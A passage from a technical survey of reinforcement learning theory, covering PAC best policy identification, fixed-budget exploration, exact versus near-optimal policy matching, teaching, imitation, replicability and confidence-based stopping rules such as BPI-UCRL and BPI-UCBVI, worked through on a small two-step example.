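Two methods partly avoid this problem. The agent could keep all T policies and draw one at random at the start of each new episode. The expected loss per episode is then exactly the average gap, and the agent does not need to compute any transitions. But this scheme is not a policy that depends only on the state and the step, and it would still sometimes use the bad policies. The agent could instead draw several candidates and test them. If the average gap is at most ε/4, at least half of the past policies have gaps of at most ε/2, so six random draws all miss them with probability at most 1/64. Running each candidate for enough fresh episodes to estimate its value to within ε/4, and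 keeping the one with the best estimate, gives an ε-optimal policy. The factor 1/δ² therefore comes from choosing a policy without testing it, and using extra data for testing removes it.

Ménard and colleagues' algorithm, BPI-UCBVI, avoids the random choice by computing an upper bound on the gap of its current policy and stopping when the bound falls to ε. According to *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026), other early work on policy identification also added stopping rules to regret algorithms. Adding a stopping rule fixes the dependence on δ, but the agent still explores as if reward during training mattered. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that low-regret exploration cannot achieve the best possible rate in every environment.

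### When the number of episodes is fixed

Money or time often limits the amount of training in advance. In the fixed-budget setting, the agent gets B episodes and must then return a policy π̂. Researchers measure success by the simple regret, V* − V^π̂. There is no ε or δ to choose, and no decision about when to stop.

The best way to explore depends on the objective. *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) studies bandits where exploration comes first and has a hard limit. The Gittins index, a classical rule for choosing arms, is optimal for maximising discounted reward along the way, but not for a fixed exploration budget followed by one final choice. A hard limit can also make some loss unavoidable, and Guha describes a case where even the optimal strategy's simple regret tends to e^(−1/2) − e^(−1), about 0.24.

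*Instance-Dependent Fixed-Budget Pure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and Jun, 2026) proposes an algorithm for MDPs called BREA (Backward Reachability Estimation and Action elimination). Its only inputs are the size of the environment and the budget B. It works from the last step of the episode to the first, because the agent can only judge an action once it knows what it will do afterwards.

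At each step, BREA first estimates the reachability of every state by replacing the real reward with one that is 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. The highest value any policy can achieve with this reward is the state's reachability. BREA then replays its stored exploration policies to sample each action's return, and repeatedly discards the action whose estimated return is furthest below that of the best action in its state, until one action per state is left. It handles states of similar reachability together, so that the budget goes to the comparisons that turn out to be close.

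The analysis allows larger errors in states that are hard to reach. The total gap is at most ε if the chosen action in each state s and step h is within ε/(CₕHWₕ(s)) of the best available. Here Wₕ(s) is the reachability, and Cₕ, the controllability coefficient, lies between 1 and S and is larger when the agent has less influence over where it ends up. In the two-step example, C₂ = 2. For ε = 0.01 the tolerance is 0.0025 in X but 0.025 in Z, which exceeds Z's action gap of 0.01, so either action in Z is good enough.

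The guarantee bounds the probability of failure for every ε above a threshold that depends on the budget. With constants and logarithmic factors left out,

P(V* − V^π̂ > ε) ≤ exp(−εB/c₁) + exp(−B/c₂(ε)),

where c₁ is a polynomial in S, A and H, and

c₂(ε) = H⁵ maxₕ Cₕ² × maxₕ Σₛ (1/Wₕ(s)) Σₐ 1/max(Δ̄ₕ(s, a), ε/Wₕ(s))².

Here Δ̄ₕ(s, a) is the action gap, or the gap to the runner-up if a is optimal. Small gaps and low reachability make c₂ large, but a larger ε limits their effect. In the two-step example, Z contributes 2,000 to the sum at ε = 0.01 and would contribute 200,000 if ε were 0.

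Because the bound holds for a range of ε, it limits the probability that the simple regret exceeds any given value in that range, such as 0.01 or 0.05. Uniform-PAC also covers all ε, but it counts bad episodes during training, whereas this guarantee concerns only the final policy. The threshold falls roughly like B^(−0.63), so halving it takes about three times the budget. In the two-step example, no policy has a gap above 0.271, and the threshold does not fall below that until B reaches about 44,000 times a factor polynomial in S, A and H. For small problems and modest budgets, the theorem therefore shows how the error scales but gives no usable numerical bound.

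The failure probability falls exponentially with B, but at an unknown rate. A user cannot calculate this probability for a particular environment because c₂ depends on action gaps and reachabilities that the agent is still trying to learn.

### What verification costs

Kim and colleagues argue that the fixed-budget setting can need fewer samples than the PAC setting because the agent does not have to verify its answer. An algorithm that decides when to stop must collect enough data to find a good policy and then enough to verify that it is good.

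A bandit example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are 100,000 arms with rewards of 0 or 1, half with mean 0.5 and half with mean 0.1. An agent that picks 20 arms at random, samples each 100 times and returns the one with the highest average returns one of the best arms more than 99% of the time. It uses 2,000 samples and never samples most of the arms.

If the agent must be (0.1, 0.05)-PAC on all bandits of this size, it must also handle those that are identical to the original bandit except that a single arm has mean 0.9. Only that arm is acceptable in those bandits, and the agent can't tell them from the original until it samples that arm. To succeed 95% of the time wherever the special arm might be, it has to sample about 95,000 different arms on average, even in the original bandit, where nearly all of that data serves only to rule out a better arm.

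Bandit researchers have proved theorems based on this observation. Kim and colleagues cite guarantees that improve with the number of good arms, and others that hold with fewer samples than arms. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "unverifiable sample complexity" for the number of samples after which an algorithm's recommendation is good, although the algorithm cannot confirm this. It gives evidence that such confirmation is unattainable in the setting it studies, bandits with linear structure.

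For MDPs, Kim and colleagues list speed-ups of this kind as an open problem, and their own bounds do not yet beat the fixed-confidence ones. A variant of BREA that takes ε as an input has a sample complexity close to that of MOCA, the fixed-confidence algorithm of Wagenmaker and colleagues. BREA's leading term contains H³ times the difficulty of the hardest step, while MOCA's contains H² times the sum of the difficulties of all H steps, which is never larger. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the fixed-budget agent not knowing in advance how to divide its episodes among the steps.

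Fixed budgets also make it harder to say which algorithm is best. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) summarises recent bandit results showing that reducing the probability of error in one environment may raise it in another, and that there may be no single measure of difficulty that one algorithm attains in every environment. Under fixed confidence, by contrast, some bandit algorithms match the lower bound in every instance as δ tends to 0.

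The argument for verification is that the method that uses fewer samples fails in some environments. With 2,000 samples, the agent in the bandit example would nearly always miss an arm with mean 0.9, and its output looks the same whether or not such an arm exists. Kim and colleagues accept that mission-critical applications may need an algorithm that verifies its answer, but they consider ε and δ a nuisance in the many applications that don't.

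Testing the returned policy afterwards estimates its value V^π̂, but the gap to optimal also depends on V*. In the two-step example, about 18,400 extra episodes are enough to estimate any policy's value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and an environment with a million states would need no more if its rewards were on the same scale. The best policy that opens with action a earns 0.50 per episode whether b leads to Y 90% or 70% of the time. It is 0.05 short of optimal in the first case and optimal in the second, and the agent cannot tell which case it is in by running that policy.

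## Near-optimal value compared with matching an exact target policy

The PAC condition, mistake counts and simple regret all depend on the reward a policy earns, not on which actions it takes. But a factory that retrains a robot, for example, may want the new policy to take exactly the same actions as the approved one, even if another policy earns just as much reward.

### Four demands on a policy

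Best policy identification usually requires a policy whose value is within ε of optimal. When ε = 0, any policy with a value gap of zero qualifies. An exact match requires the policy to take the same action as a designated target policy in every state at every step, including states it never reaches. A behavioural match requires it to produce the same distribution over trajectories as an expert, so that an observer could not tell the two apart from any number of episodes.

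In the two-step example, these demands let through very different numbers of the 16 deterministic policies:

| Demand | Condition on the returned policy | Policies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal value, ε = 0.1 | Value of at least 0.45 | 8 |
| Near-optimal value, ε = 0.01 | Value of at least 0.54 | 4 |
| Optimality | Value of 0.55 | 2 |
| Behavioural match with an optimal expert | Same probability for every trajectory | 2 |
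| Exact match with a given table of actions | Same action in all four states | 1 |

The eight policies that pass at ε = 0.1 include the four that open with a and choose well in X, even though no optimal policy opens with a. At ε = 0.01 these four fail, but the two that open with b and choose badly in Z still pass. The two optimal policies differ only in X, which neither ever visits.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) describes a policy's behaviour by the Markov chain it induces, which consists of the states the policy can visit and the probabilities of moving between them. Two policies with the same chain are observationally indistinguishable. A policy that opens with b never reaches X, so its choice there doesn't affect the chain, and two policies therefore match an optimal expert's behaviour.

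The number of policies that reproduce the expert's behaviour depends on the expert. If the expert opens with a and chooses well in X, there are four, and none of them is optimal. An exact copy has the same value as the expert, whether or not the expert is optimal.

Research on exact identification often assumes that the environment has a single optimal policy, so that a policy is optimal only if it matches the target exactly. Al Marjani and Proutiere (2021) make this assumption in *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*, and *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* makes it too. The two-step example violates this assumption if only the value from the start state counts. If the policy must be optimal from every state, only one policy qualifies, the one that also takes the better action in X.

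### What it costs to settle state Z

The difference between four passing policies and two comes down to the action in Z. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages of bounded random quantities stray from their means, gives the price of getting it right. Suppose the agent samples two actions n times each, with rewards between 0 and 1, and their true means differ by Δ. The probability that the worse action has at least as high an average as the better one is at most exp(−nΔ²). This falls to δ when

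n = ln(1/δ) / Δ².

With δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 3. In Z the gap is 0.01, so the agent needs about 30,000 samples per action, or 60,000 visits in total. It reaches Z in one episode out of ten, so this takes about 600,000 episodes. In Y the gap is 0.30, and 34 samples per action are enough.

| State | Samples per action | Episodes needed | Loss per episode from a wrong choice, if the policy opens with b |
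|---|---|---|---|
| X | 300 | 600 | 0 |
| Y | 34 | about 76 | 0.27 |
| Z | about 30,000 | about 600,000 | 0.001 |

A policy with the wrong action in Z loses one unit of reward every thousand episodes. To be optimal, the agent must avoid this loss, which takes 600,000 episodes. Matching the policy that is best in every state takes another 600 episodes in X, but these don't increase the reward of a policy that starts with b.

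The earlier estimate for Z, 93,000 episodes, was lower because it used the true variance of the rewards there, which is small because they are almost always 0. The agent does not know this in advance, so the higher estimate uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any rewards between 0 and 1. Both estimates assume the agent knows that the gap is at least 0.01. Without that knowledge, it needs a sequential test and more data.

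### Why value and agreement come apart

The earlier rule that a policy's action gaps add up to its value gap has a short proof, which takes one step at a time. Suppose policy π takes action a in state s at step h, and let Qₕ^π(s, a) be the expected reward from taking a and then following π. Adding and subtracting Qₕ*(s, a) gives

Vₕ*(s) − Vₕ^π(s) = [Vₕ*(s) − Qₕ*(s, a)] + [Qₕ*(s, a) − Qₕ^π(s, a)].

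The difference Vₕ* − Qₕ* is the action gap, Δₕ(s, a). In the difference Qₕ* − Qₕ^π the immediate reward cancels, because both terms begin with the same action, and what remains is the expected shortfall from the next state:

Vₕ*(s) − Vₕ^π(s) = Δₕ(s, a) + Σ pₕ(s′ | s, a) × [Vₕ₊₁*(s′) − Vₕ₊₁^π(s′)].

The same equation applies to the shortfall at s′, and so on until the episode ends and the shortfall is zero. Therefore

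V* − V^π = E_π[Δ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Δ_H(s_H, a_H)],

where E_π is the average over trajectories that π generates. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses the identity to turn the total regret of a learning agent into a sum of action gaps.

*Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) proves a more general version, in which the reference can be any optimal policy, even one that acts badly in states it never reaches. For example, relative to the optimal policy that would choose the worse action in X, starting with action *a* loses 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15, and then choosing the better action in X gains 0.10. The net loss is 0.05, which is the correct value gap.

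The identity implies that a policy loses little value if it rarely disagrees with an optimal target. The action gap is zero where the two agree and at most H elsewhere, so the loss is at most H times the expected number of disagreements per episode. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a bound that also holds when the target is not optimal. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, a policy's value falls short of the target's by at most R times the probability that the two disagree at least once in an episode. In the two-step example, R is 1 and the policy that errs only in Z disagrees with the target in 10% of episodes, so the bound on its loss is 0.1. Its actual loss is 0.001.

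"Rare" has to mean rare per episode, though. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains how errors compound when a learner cannot get back on track. Suppose an episode has 100 steps worth 1 each, the learner takes a wrong action in 0.1% of steps while it is on the target's path, and one wrong action forfeits the reward from that step onward. Although the learner agrees with the target on 99.9% of steps along that path, it goes wrong in about 9.5% of episodes and loses about 4.9 units of reward on average.

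Conversely, a small value gap allows frequent disagreement. If each wrong action loses only 0.0001 in value, a policy that disagrees with the target at all 100 steps of an episode has a value gap of 0.01. If two actions are equally good, a policy can disagree forever without losing any value. The identity limits disagreements to ε/Δ_min per episode, but only when every wrong action has an action gap of at least some Δ_min > 0. In the two-step example, that limit is one disagreement per episode at ε = 0.01.

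If the target policy's value exceeds that of every other deterministic policy by more than ε, a deterministic policy must match the target exactly to be within ε of its value. No target meets this condition in the two-step example, because there is always another policy that differs only in a state the target never visits and so has the same value.

### When a teacher supplies the target

In best policy identification, the agent has to work out its target policy from noisy rewards, and most of its data goes into doing so. The problem changes if someone already knows the target.

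*The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) studies a teacher who trains a student by choosing its rewards. The student uses Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimated action-values, updates one entry after each step, and usually takes the action with the highest entry. The teacher sees this table and knows the update rule, so it can always choose a reward that makes the action just taken rank highest or lowest in its state.

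Training ends as soon as the student's policy equals the target. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues compare this setting with best policy identification, because both have a training phase followed by a test phase with a fixed policy. But here the teacher decides when to stop, and the target need not be optimal. The student's value estimates need not be accurate either, as long as they rank the target's action first in every state.

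The teaching dimension is the number of steps that the best possible teacher needs on average, for the hardest combination of target, starting table and environment. It depends on the teacher's powers:

- A teacher who can place the student in any state and choose its action needs S steps, one per state.
- If the student chooses its own actions, the teacher needs S(A − 1) steps, since the target action may start at the bottom of the ranking.
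- A teacher who controls only the rewards needs up to a constant times SAH × (1/((1 − q)p_min))^L steps. Here q is the probability that the student explores at random, p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability, and L is the number of steps on the shortest path to the most remote state.

In the two-step example, a teacher who controls only the rewards can get the student to adopt the target action at Z in a single visit, by rewarding it heavily if it takes that action and punishing it if it takes the other. A student that always opens with b reaches Z after ten episodes on average, whereas an agent that has to find the better action itself needs 600,000 episodes. The teacher should teach the start state last, because the student must open with a to reach X and with b to reach Y and Z.

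The exponent L comes from requiring the student to match the target policy exactly. If the path to some state takes five transitions, each with probability 0.1, a student needs 100,000 episodes on average to get there once. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues point out that algorithms designed for near-optimal value avoid this exponential dependence, because a state that no policy is likely to reach hardly affects the value.

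A teacher can also be hostile. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who alters the rewards or transition probabilities during training, without knowing the agent's algorithm. These changes make the target policy better than every other deterministic policy by a margin m in long-run average reward. To confirm this, the attacker only has to compare the target with the S(A − 1) policies that differ from it in one state, rather than all A^S − 1 alternatives.

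An agent that optimises correctly in the altered environment then adopts the attacker's policy. If m is larger than ε, the target is the only ε-optimal deterministic policy, so a PAC algorithm that outputs deterministic policies would return it with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm's guarantee would hold only for the altered environment. The attack relies on the assumption that every policy keeps visiting every state, which rules out pairs like the two optimal policies in the example.

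Rakhsha and colleagues study agents with low regret, which may never settle on one policy, so the attacker has no moment at which the job is done. They measure success by the share of steps on which the agent's action differs from the target's. After T steps, the expected share is at most

(μ/m) × (expected regret + 2v) / T,

where μ is at most 1 and v is a constant that depends on the altered environment. If the margin is 0.1, the regret after a million steps is 1,000 and v is small, at most about 1% of actions differ from the target's. As with mistake counts, the bound does not say when these differences occur. In simulations with four states and two actions, a standard low-regret algorithm did learn to follow the target.

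### When an expert supplies the target

In imitation learning, the learner receives recorded episodes of an expert but no rewards. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the aim as replicating the expert's behaviour rather than, in general, outperforming the expert. The basic method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded state.

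Rajaraman and colleagues show that, with N recorded episodes and a deterministic expert, behaviour cloning loses at most a constant times SH²/N in value on average. The learner knows what to do in any state where it has seen the expert act. At each step, the average probability of being in a state that appears in no recording is at most of order S/N. Reaching such a state can lose the learner up to H in value, and this can happen at any of the H steps, which gives the factor of H². No method has a better worst case, even if the learner can run N episodes itself and ask the expert for advice in every state it meets. Knowing the transition probabilities reduces the loss to order SH^(3/2)/N.

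The loss falls like 1/N, so halving it takes twice as many episodes. An agent that learns from rewards needs four times as many, because its data requirement grows like 1/ε². The expert always takes the same action in a given state, so the learner only needs to see it once. In the two-step example, 29 recordings of an optimal expert include a visit to Z with probability above 95%. However many recordings there are, none shows the expert's choice in X, so imitation can achieve a behavioural match here but not an exact one.

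Foster and colleagues connect behaviour and value more generally by analysing behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner by log(1/p) when it gave probability p to the expert's action. Minimising this loss over a class Π of candidate policies selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most likely. They measure the difference between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with nothing in common. If Π contains the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ this distance is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n after n recorded trajectories.

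For a deterministic expert, the loss in value is at most 4R times the distance. Combining the two steps, Foster and colleagues bound the loss by 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n. With the 16 policies of the example and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.01 after about 5,200 recordings, far more than the 29 above. But it holds in any environment and depends on the horizon only through R and the size of Π.

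When an expert randomises, matching its value takes fewer recordings than matching its action probabilities. Rajaraman and colleagues note that with A actions and N recordings, the error in the learner's action frequencies shrinks only like √(A/N), even with one state. The average loss in value falls like 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, because recordings that overrepresent a good action offset those that underrepresent it.

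Imitation has no stopping rule, since the learner uses whatever recordings it has, but anyone with new recordings of the expert can check the result. Two deterministic policies follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability of at least one disagreement in an episode, which Foster and colleagues use, is the same whether the learner or the expert acts. If the learner would have taken the expert's action at every step of 299 new recordings, one can conclude with 95% confidence that they disagree in fewer than 1% of episodes, and therefore that the learner's value is less than 0.01R below the expert's. Best policy identification allows no such test, since nobody has the optimal policy to compare against.

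### When separate runs must agree

Matching can matter when an agent is retrained, even if no target policy was specified. Two runs of a PAC algorithm can return different policies that are both ε-optimal. Replicable learning aims to make both runs return the same policy, so the policy from one run in effect becomes the target for the other.

*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses Impagliazzo and colleagues' definition of replicability, which calls an algorithm ρ-replicable if two runs with the same random seed but fresh data return the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) compares this with global stability, a stricter property that does not let the runs share a seed. Global stability is equivalent to list replicability, which requires the output to come,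 with high probability, from a short list that is the same for every run.

*List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) achieves this with a rule that avoids close decisions. The agent draws a tolerance at random, then takes the first action in a fixed order that is within that tolerance of the best.

In a simplified version of the rule for the two-step example, the tolerance is uniform between 0.02 and 0.06, and the agent knows each action gap to within 0.004. In Z, where the gap is 0.01, both actions are always acceptable, so every run takes the same one without finding out which is better. In X and Y, the worse action is never acceptable. At the start the gap is 0.05, so the agent takes b if the tolerance is small and a if it is large. Every run therefore returns one of two policies, each with a value gap of at most 0.05.

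Two runs with the same seed use the same tolerance, so they can disagree only if it falls between 0.046 and 0.054, which has probability 0.2. Halving that probability requires estimates twice as precise, which takes four times as much data. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a lower bound with the same dependence, 1/ρ², for one class of algorithms, where ρ is the allowed probability that two runs disagree.

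No PAC algorithm can guarantee a list of length one, even for two-armed bandits. Suppose the first arm has mean 0.50, the second arm's mean rises gradually from 0.40 to 0.60, and ε = 0.05. The algorithm must nearly always return the first arm when the second arm's mean is 0.40, and the second arm when it is 0.60. For a fixed number of samples, the probability of returning the first arm changes continuously with the second arm's mean, so at some mean the algorithm returns each arm with probability one half.

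Zhang, Chen and colleagues show how to convert any PAC algorithm for finite MDPs into one whose list contains on the order of S²AH² policies. For 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is about 160,000 policies, ignoring constants, compared with about 10¹²⁰ deterministic policies. For very small ε and δ, no algorithm can guarantee a list shorter than 107 in every environment of that size. After the conversion, the number of samples grows like a power of 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). They also give an algorithm that restricts the sequence of policies the agent tries during training, which matters in clinical trials because exploration affects people.

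Learning runs need fewer samples to agree on a policy when they share a random seed. According to *From Generative to Episodic* (2025), online agents can replicably learn a near-optimal policy in short-horizon environments from about S²A samples, whereas the best earlier method needed S⁷A⁷. Ordinary PAC learning scales with SA, so replicability multiplies the number of samples needed by roughly S.

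*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that agreement between runs is not useful by itself, because an algorithm that always returns the same constant policy achieves it perfectly. The paper's objective therefore combines high return with similar behaviour across runs.

| Setting | Who has the target | When training is finished | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy identification | Nobody | The data limit the value gap to ε | The agent, with error probability δ |
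| Teaching | The teacher | The student's actions equal the target's | The teacher, by reading the student's table |
| Poisoning | The attacker | Never, but mismatches become rarer | The attacker, by counting mismatches |
| Imitation | The expert | The recordings run out | Anyone with fresh recordings |
| Replicable learning | Nobody | Each run stops by its own rule | Anyone who can repeat the training |

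### Is an exact match worth the price?

The best reason to want an exact match is that the reward may omit something important. In the two-step example, a policy that starts with b reaches Z in 10% of episodes, while one that starts with a never does. Suppose a machine wears out in Z and the rewards do not reflect this. Both kinds of policy satisfy a guarantee of value within 0.1, so a retrained agent could start visiting Z without violating it, and users who had approved the old policy would be right to object.

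They could instead require the property they care about. Gross and colleagues use a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from a formal model of the environment, which can check whether a policy reaches an unsafe state with probability below 0.1. In the example, it would reject every policy that opens with b and accept every policy that opens with a, whatever the policy does elsewhere. But this check needs an accurate model, which the agent in best policy identification does not start with.

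Predictability and ease of audit are weaker reasons to require an exact target policy than they seem. Training produces a fixed policy either way, and an auditor can inspect an ε-optimal table as easily as an optimal one. Agreement between runs matters when someone has to repeat the training, such as to debug it or replicate an experiment. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) distinguishes replaying a recorded output, which should give exactly the same result, from generating a new one. In its experiments, a result that depended on random selection was −187.02 with the first random stream and as low as −206.17 across five later ones.

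The case against exact matching is strongest when the agent must find the target itself. Besides the 600,000 episodes needed to find it, the target may change. If the mean of the better action in Z fell from 0.10 to 0.08, the optimal table would change, but a policy that kept the old action would lose only 0.001 per episode. A user who needs predictability would do better to accept an ε-optimal policy, freeze it and test it for specific properties. When a teacher or an expert supplies the target, matching it can take little data, and the main question is whether the target is good.

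Even then, a match is known to hold only in the environment where it was checked. Gross and colleagues trained several neural networks to copy the same expert from different random seeds. Some of the networks induced identical Markov chains but relied on different features of the state; one might use fuel level, for example, and another position. When the environment changed, combining such policies could be more robust than using any one of them, so the policies no longer performed alike.

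## Stopping when the possible loss in value is small enough

In best policy identification, the agent has no optimal policy to compare against, so it cannot measure its own value gap. But it can use its data to compute a bound that the gap is very unlikely to exceed, by subtracting a lower bound on the value of the policy it would output from an upper bound on V*. For ε > 0, the standard stopping rule ends training as soon as this difference falls to ε or below.

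An agent that looks at its data can stop sooner in an easy environment, whereas a number of episodes fixed in advance has to be enough for the hardest environment in the class. Fixing the number would be simpler, though, and it need not be much worse for small δ. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, mention a fixed-length method whose number of episodes grows like log²(1/δ), compared with log(1/δ) for the best stopping rules.

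### Building the ceiling and the floor

BPI-UCRL, an algorithm from the same paper, is the simplest complete example. The agent runs episodes in a finite MDP whose rewards it knows, so only the transition probabilities are uncertain.

The agent starts from an empirical model. It records the number of times n it has taken action a in state s at step h, and how often each next state s′ followed. Dividing the second count by n gives the estimate p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a). If n = 0, the estimate is 1/S for every next state.

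These estimates are off by unknown amounts. So for each pair and step the agent also keeps a confidence set, which contains every distribution q over next states that the counts have not yet ruled out. The test uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p̂ₕ(· | s, a), q) ≤ β(n, δ)/n, where β(n, δ) = log(2SAH/δ) + (S − 1) log(e(1 + n/(S − 1))).

For an untried pair every distribution passes. As n grows, β grows only logarithmically, so the set shrinks around the estimate.

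The agent then runs backward induction twice. In one pass it assumes the most favourable distribution in each confidence set, and in the other the least favourable. Write Uₕ(s) for the resulting ceiling and Lₕ(s) for the floor, both zero after the last step:

Uₕ(s) = maxₐ [rₕ(s, a) + max_q Σ q(s′) Uₕ₊₁(s′)],

Lₕ(s) = maxₐ [rₕ(s, a) + min_q Σ q(s′) Lₕ₊₁(s′)].

In the next episode, the agent follows the actions that attain the upper bound. It stops when U₁ − L₁ ≤ ε at the start state and outputs the actions that attain the lower bound.

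The correctness proof takes one line. Suppose that every confidence set contains the true transition probabilities. Then U₁ is at least V*. The output policy π̂ is worth at least L₁, because L₁ is the value this very policy would have if every transition distribution were as bad as the data allow. When the agent stops,

V^π̂ ≥ L₁ ≥ U₁ − ε ≥ V* − ε.

Only the start state's interval has to be narrow. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast this with an earlier rule by Even-Dar and colleagues, which requires a narrow interval for every state and every action the agent has not eliminated. Meeting that requirement may take very long if some states are hard to reach. BPI-UCRL weights each state's uncertainty roughly by the chance of reaching that state, so a state that appears in one episode out of ten adds only about a tenth of its uncertainty to the start state's interval.

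### The rule in the two-step example

Suppose that the agent in the two-step example knows all the mean rewards, knows that a leads to X, and knows that b leads to either Y or Z. The only unknown is p, the probability that b leads to Y. Opening with a is worth 0.50 and opening with b is worth 0.1 + 0.5p. With two possible next states and a single confidence set, the threshold for δ = 0.05 simplifies to β = log(1/0.05) + log(e(1 + n)). If b leads to Y in exactly 90% of its tries, the calculation develops like this:

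| Tries of b | Values of p still possible | Ceiling U₁ | Floor L₁ | U₁ − L₁ | First action of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 | a |
| 100 | 0.733 to 0.980 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.090 | a |
| 1,000 | 0.850 to 0.939 | 0.569 | 0.525 | 0.044 | b |
| 25,400 | 0.890 to 0.910 | 0.555 | 0.545 | 0.010 | b |

With ε = 0.1, the agent recommends a before the first episode, because choosing a over b can lose at most 0.1. BPI-UCRL explores optimistically, but it bases its recommendation on the lowest value each action might plausibly have. After 100 tries the best estimate already favours b, yet the agent would still output a, because b might be worth as little as 0.467.

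For ε = 0.01, the agent stops after about 25,400 episodes, much later than necessary. After 261 tries, every value of p still possible is above 0.8, so b is the better opening in every environment consistent with the data, and the policy's possible loss is zero. The agent continues for about 25,000 more episodes because the ceiling and the floor are computed with different values of p, so their difference also includes uncertainty about how much b is worth. In the extreme case of an environment with one action per state, the only policy is optimal, but BPI-UCRL would still run until it had estimated that policy's value to within ε.

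Bandit algorithms avoid this waste. Kaufmann describes one called LUCB, which never compares the leading arm with itself. It stops when the leading arm's lower confidence bound exceeds every other arm's upper confidence bound minus ε. If a and b are the arms, the agent can stop once b is certain to be worth more than 0.49, which takes about 185 tries. (The evidence calculation for telling 90% from 70% gave a minimum of about 23.) In a larger MDP, the leading policy must be compared with every other policy. There are exponentially many of these, and they share most of their transitions with the leader, so the comparison is harder to compute. The likelihood-ratio rules for exact identification, in the next section, are one way to make this comparison.

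The full BPI-UCRL algorithm has to learn where a and b lead, so it needs a larger threshold and more confidence sets. By the same calculation, it would stop after opening with b about 71,000 times and with a at most a few dozen times.

### Why the confidence sets must hold at all times

The proof above needs the confidence sets to contain the truth when the agent stops, and the data determine when that is. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is not enough, because it is guaranteed to contain the truth in 95% of runs only when the sample size is fixed in advance.

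The more often a 95% interval is checked, the more likely it is to miss the true value at least once. For averages of normally distributed data, the chance of this is 14% with 5 equally spaced checks, 19% with 10, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. If the checks are so far apart that they are nearly independent, the chance grows as fast as it does for separate training runs, to about 64% after 20 checks. It approaches 1 as the number of checks increases without limit.

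A miss can cause a wrong answer. In the simplified example, suppose that b leads to Y in barely more than 82% of episodes. Then b is worth barely more than 0.51, so outputting a is a mistake for ε = 0.01. An ordinary 95% interval for p becomes narrow enough to justify stopping after about 5,700 episodes. If the agent checks the interval every 57 episodes until then, the interval lies entirely below the true value at some check in close to a fifth of runs. In those runs the ceiling falls to 0.51 too early and the agent stops and outputs a, although the user asked for a wrong answer in at most 5% of runs.

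BPI-UCRL uses an inequality that holds for every sample size at once. Ménard and colleagues reproduce its proof from earlier work by Jonsson and colleagues, and the proof is easiest to understand as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each next state at odds that are fair under the true distribution p. The gambler believes the distribution is q, so after n draws the fortune is the product of the ratios q(s′)/p(s′) for the states that came up. Because the odds are fair, the expected fortune is always 1, so the probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

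Now let the gambler spread the initial unit evenly over all possible beliefs q. With m possible next states, the fortune after n draws is at least exp(n KL(p̂, p)) divided by (e(1 + n/(m − 1)))^(m−1). Since it stays below 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, taking logarithms gives

n KL(p̂, p) ≤ log(1/δ) + (m − 1) log(e(1 + n/(m − 1))) for every n simultaneously.

Each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step gets a failure probability of δ/(2SAH), so the probability that any of the sets fails is at most δ/2. This is why BPI-UCRL's threshold contains log(2SAH/δ) instead of log(1/δ). The remaining δ/2 covers a statement about visit counts that is needed only for the bound on τ.

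With this protection, the interval in the example where b leads to Y 82% of the time needs about 43,000 episodes to become as narrow as the ordinary one is after 5,700. The step is easy to overlook. Kaufmann and colleagues believe that the threshold in Fiechter's 1994 algorithm is too small, because it does not grow with n and the argument leaves out some of the necessary union bounds.

With probability at least 1 − δ, U₁ − L₁ bounds the loss of the current output after all episodes simultaneously. A user can therefore check the bound only every thousandth episode to save computation, change ε after seeing how training is going, or stop when the money runs out and report the current bound. Only δ has to stay fixed, because the confidence sets depend on it.

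### BPI-UCBVI: a direct bound on the gap

BPI-UCRL's confidence sets account for errors in the whole vector of transition probabilities, but the agent needs those probabilities only to average the value of the next state. BPI-UCBVI, the algorithm of Ménard and colleagues, uses this fact to get a better rate in S and H, which the section on the worst case covers.

Let π be the policy that the agent would follow in the next episode, the one that attains the algorithm's ceiling. The agent computes a bound G on the gap of π, again working backwards from zero after the last step:

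Gₕ(s, a) = min{H, 6√(Var β*/n) + 36H²β/n + (1 + 3/H) Σ p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) Gₕ₊₁(s′, πₕ₊₁(s′))}.

It stops when G₁ ≤ ε for the start state and the action that π takes there, and it outputs π.

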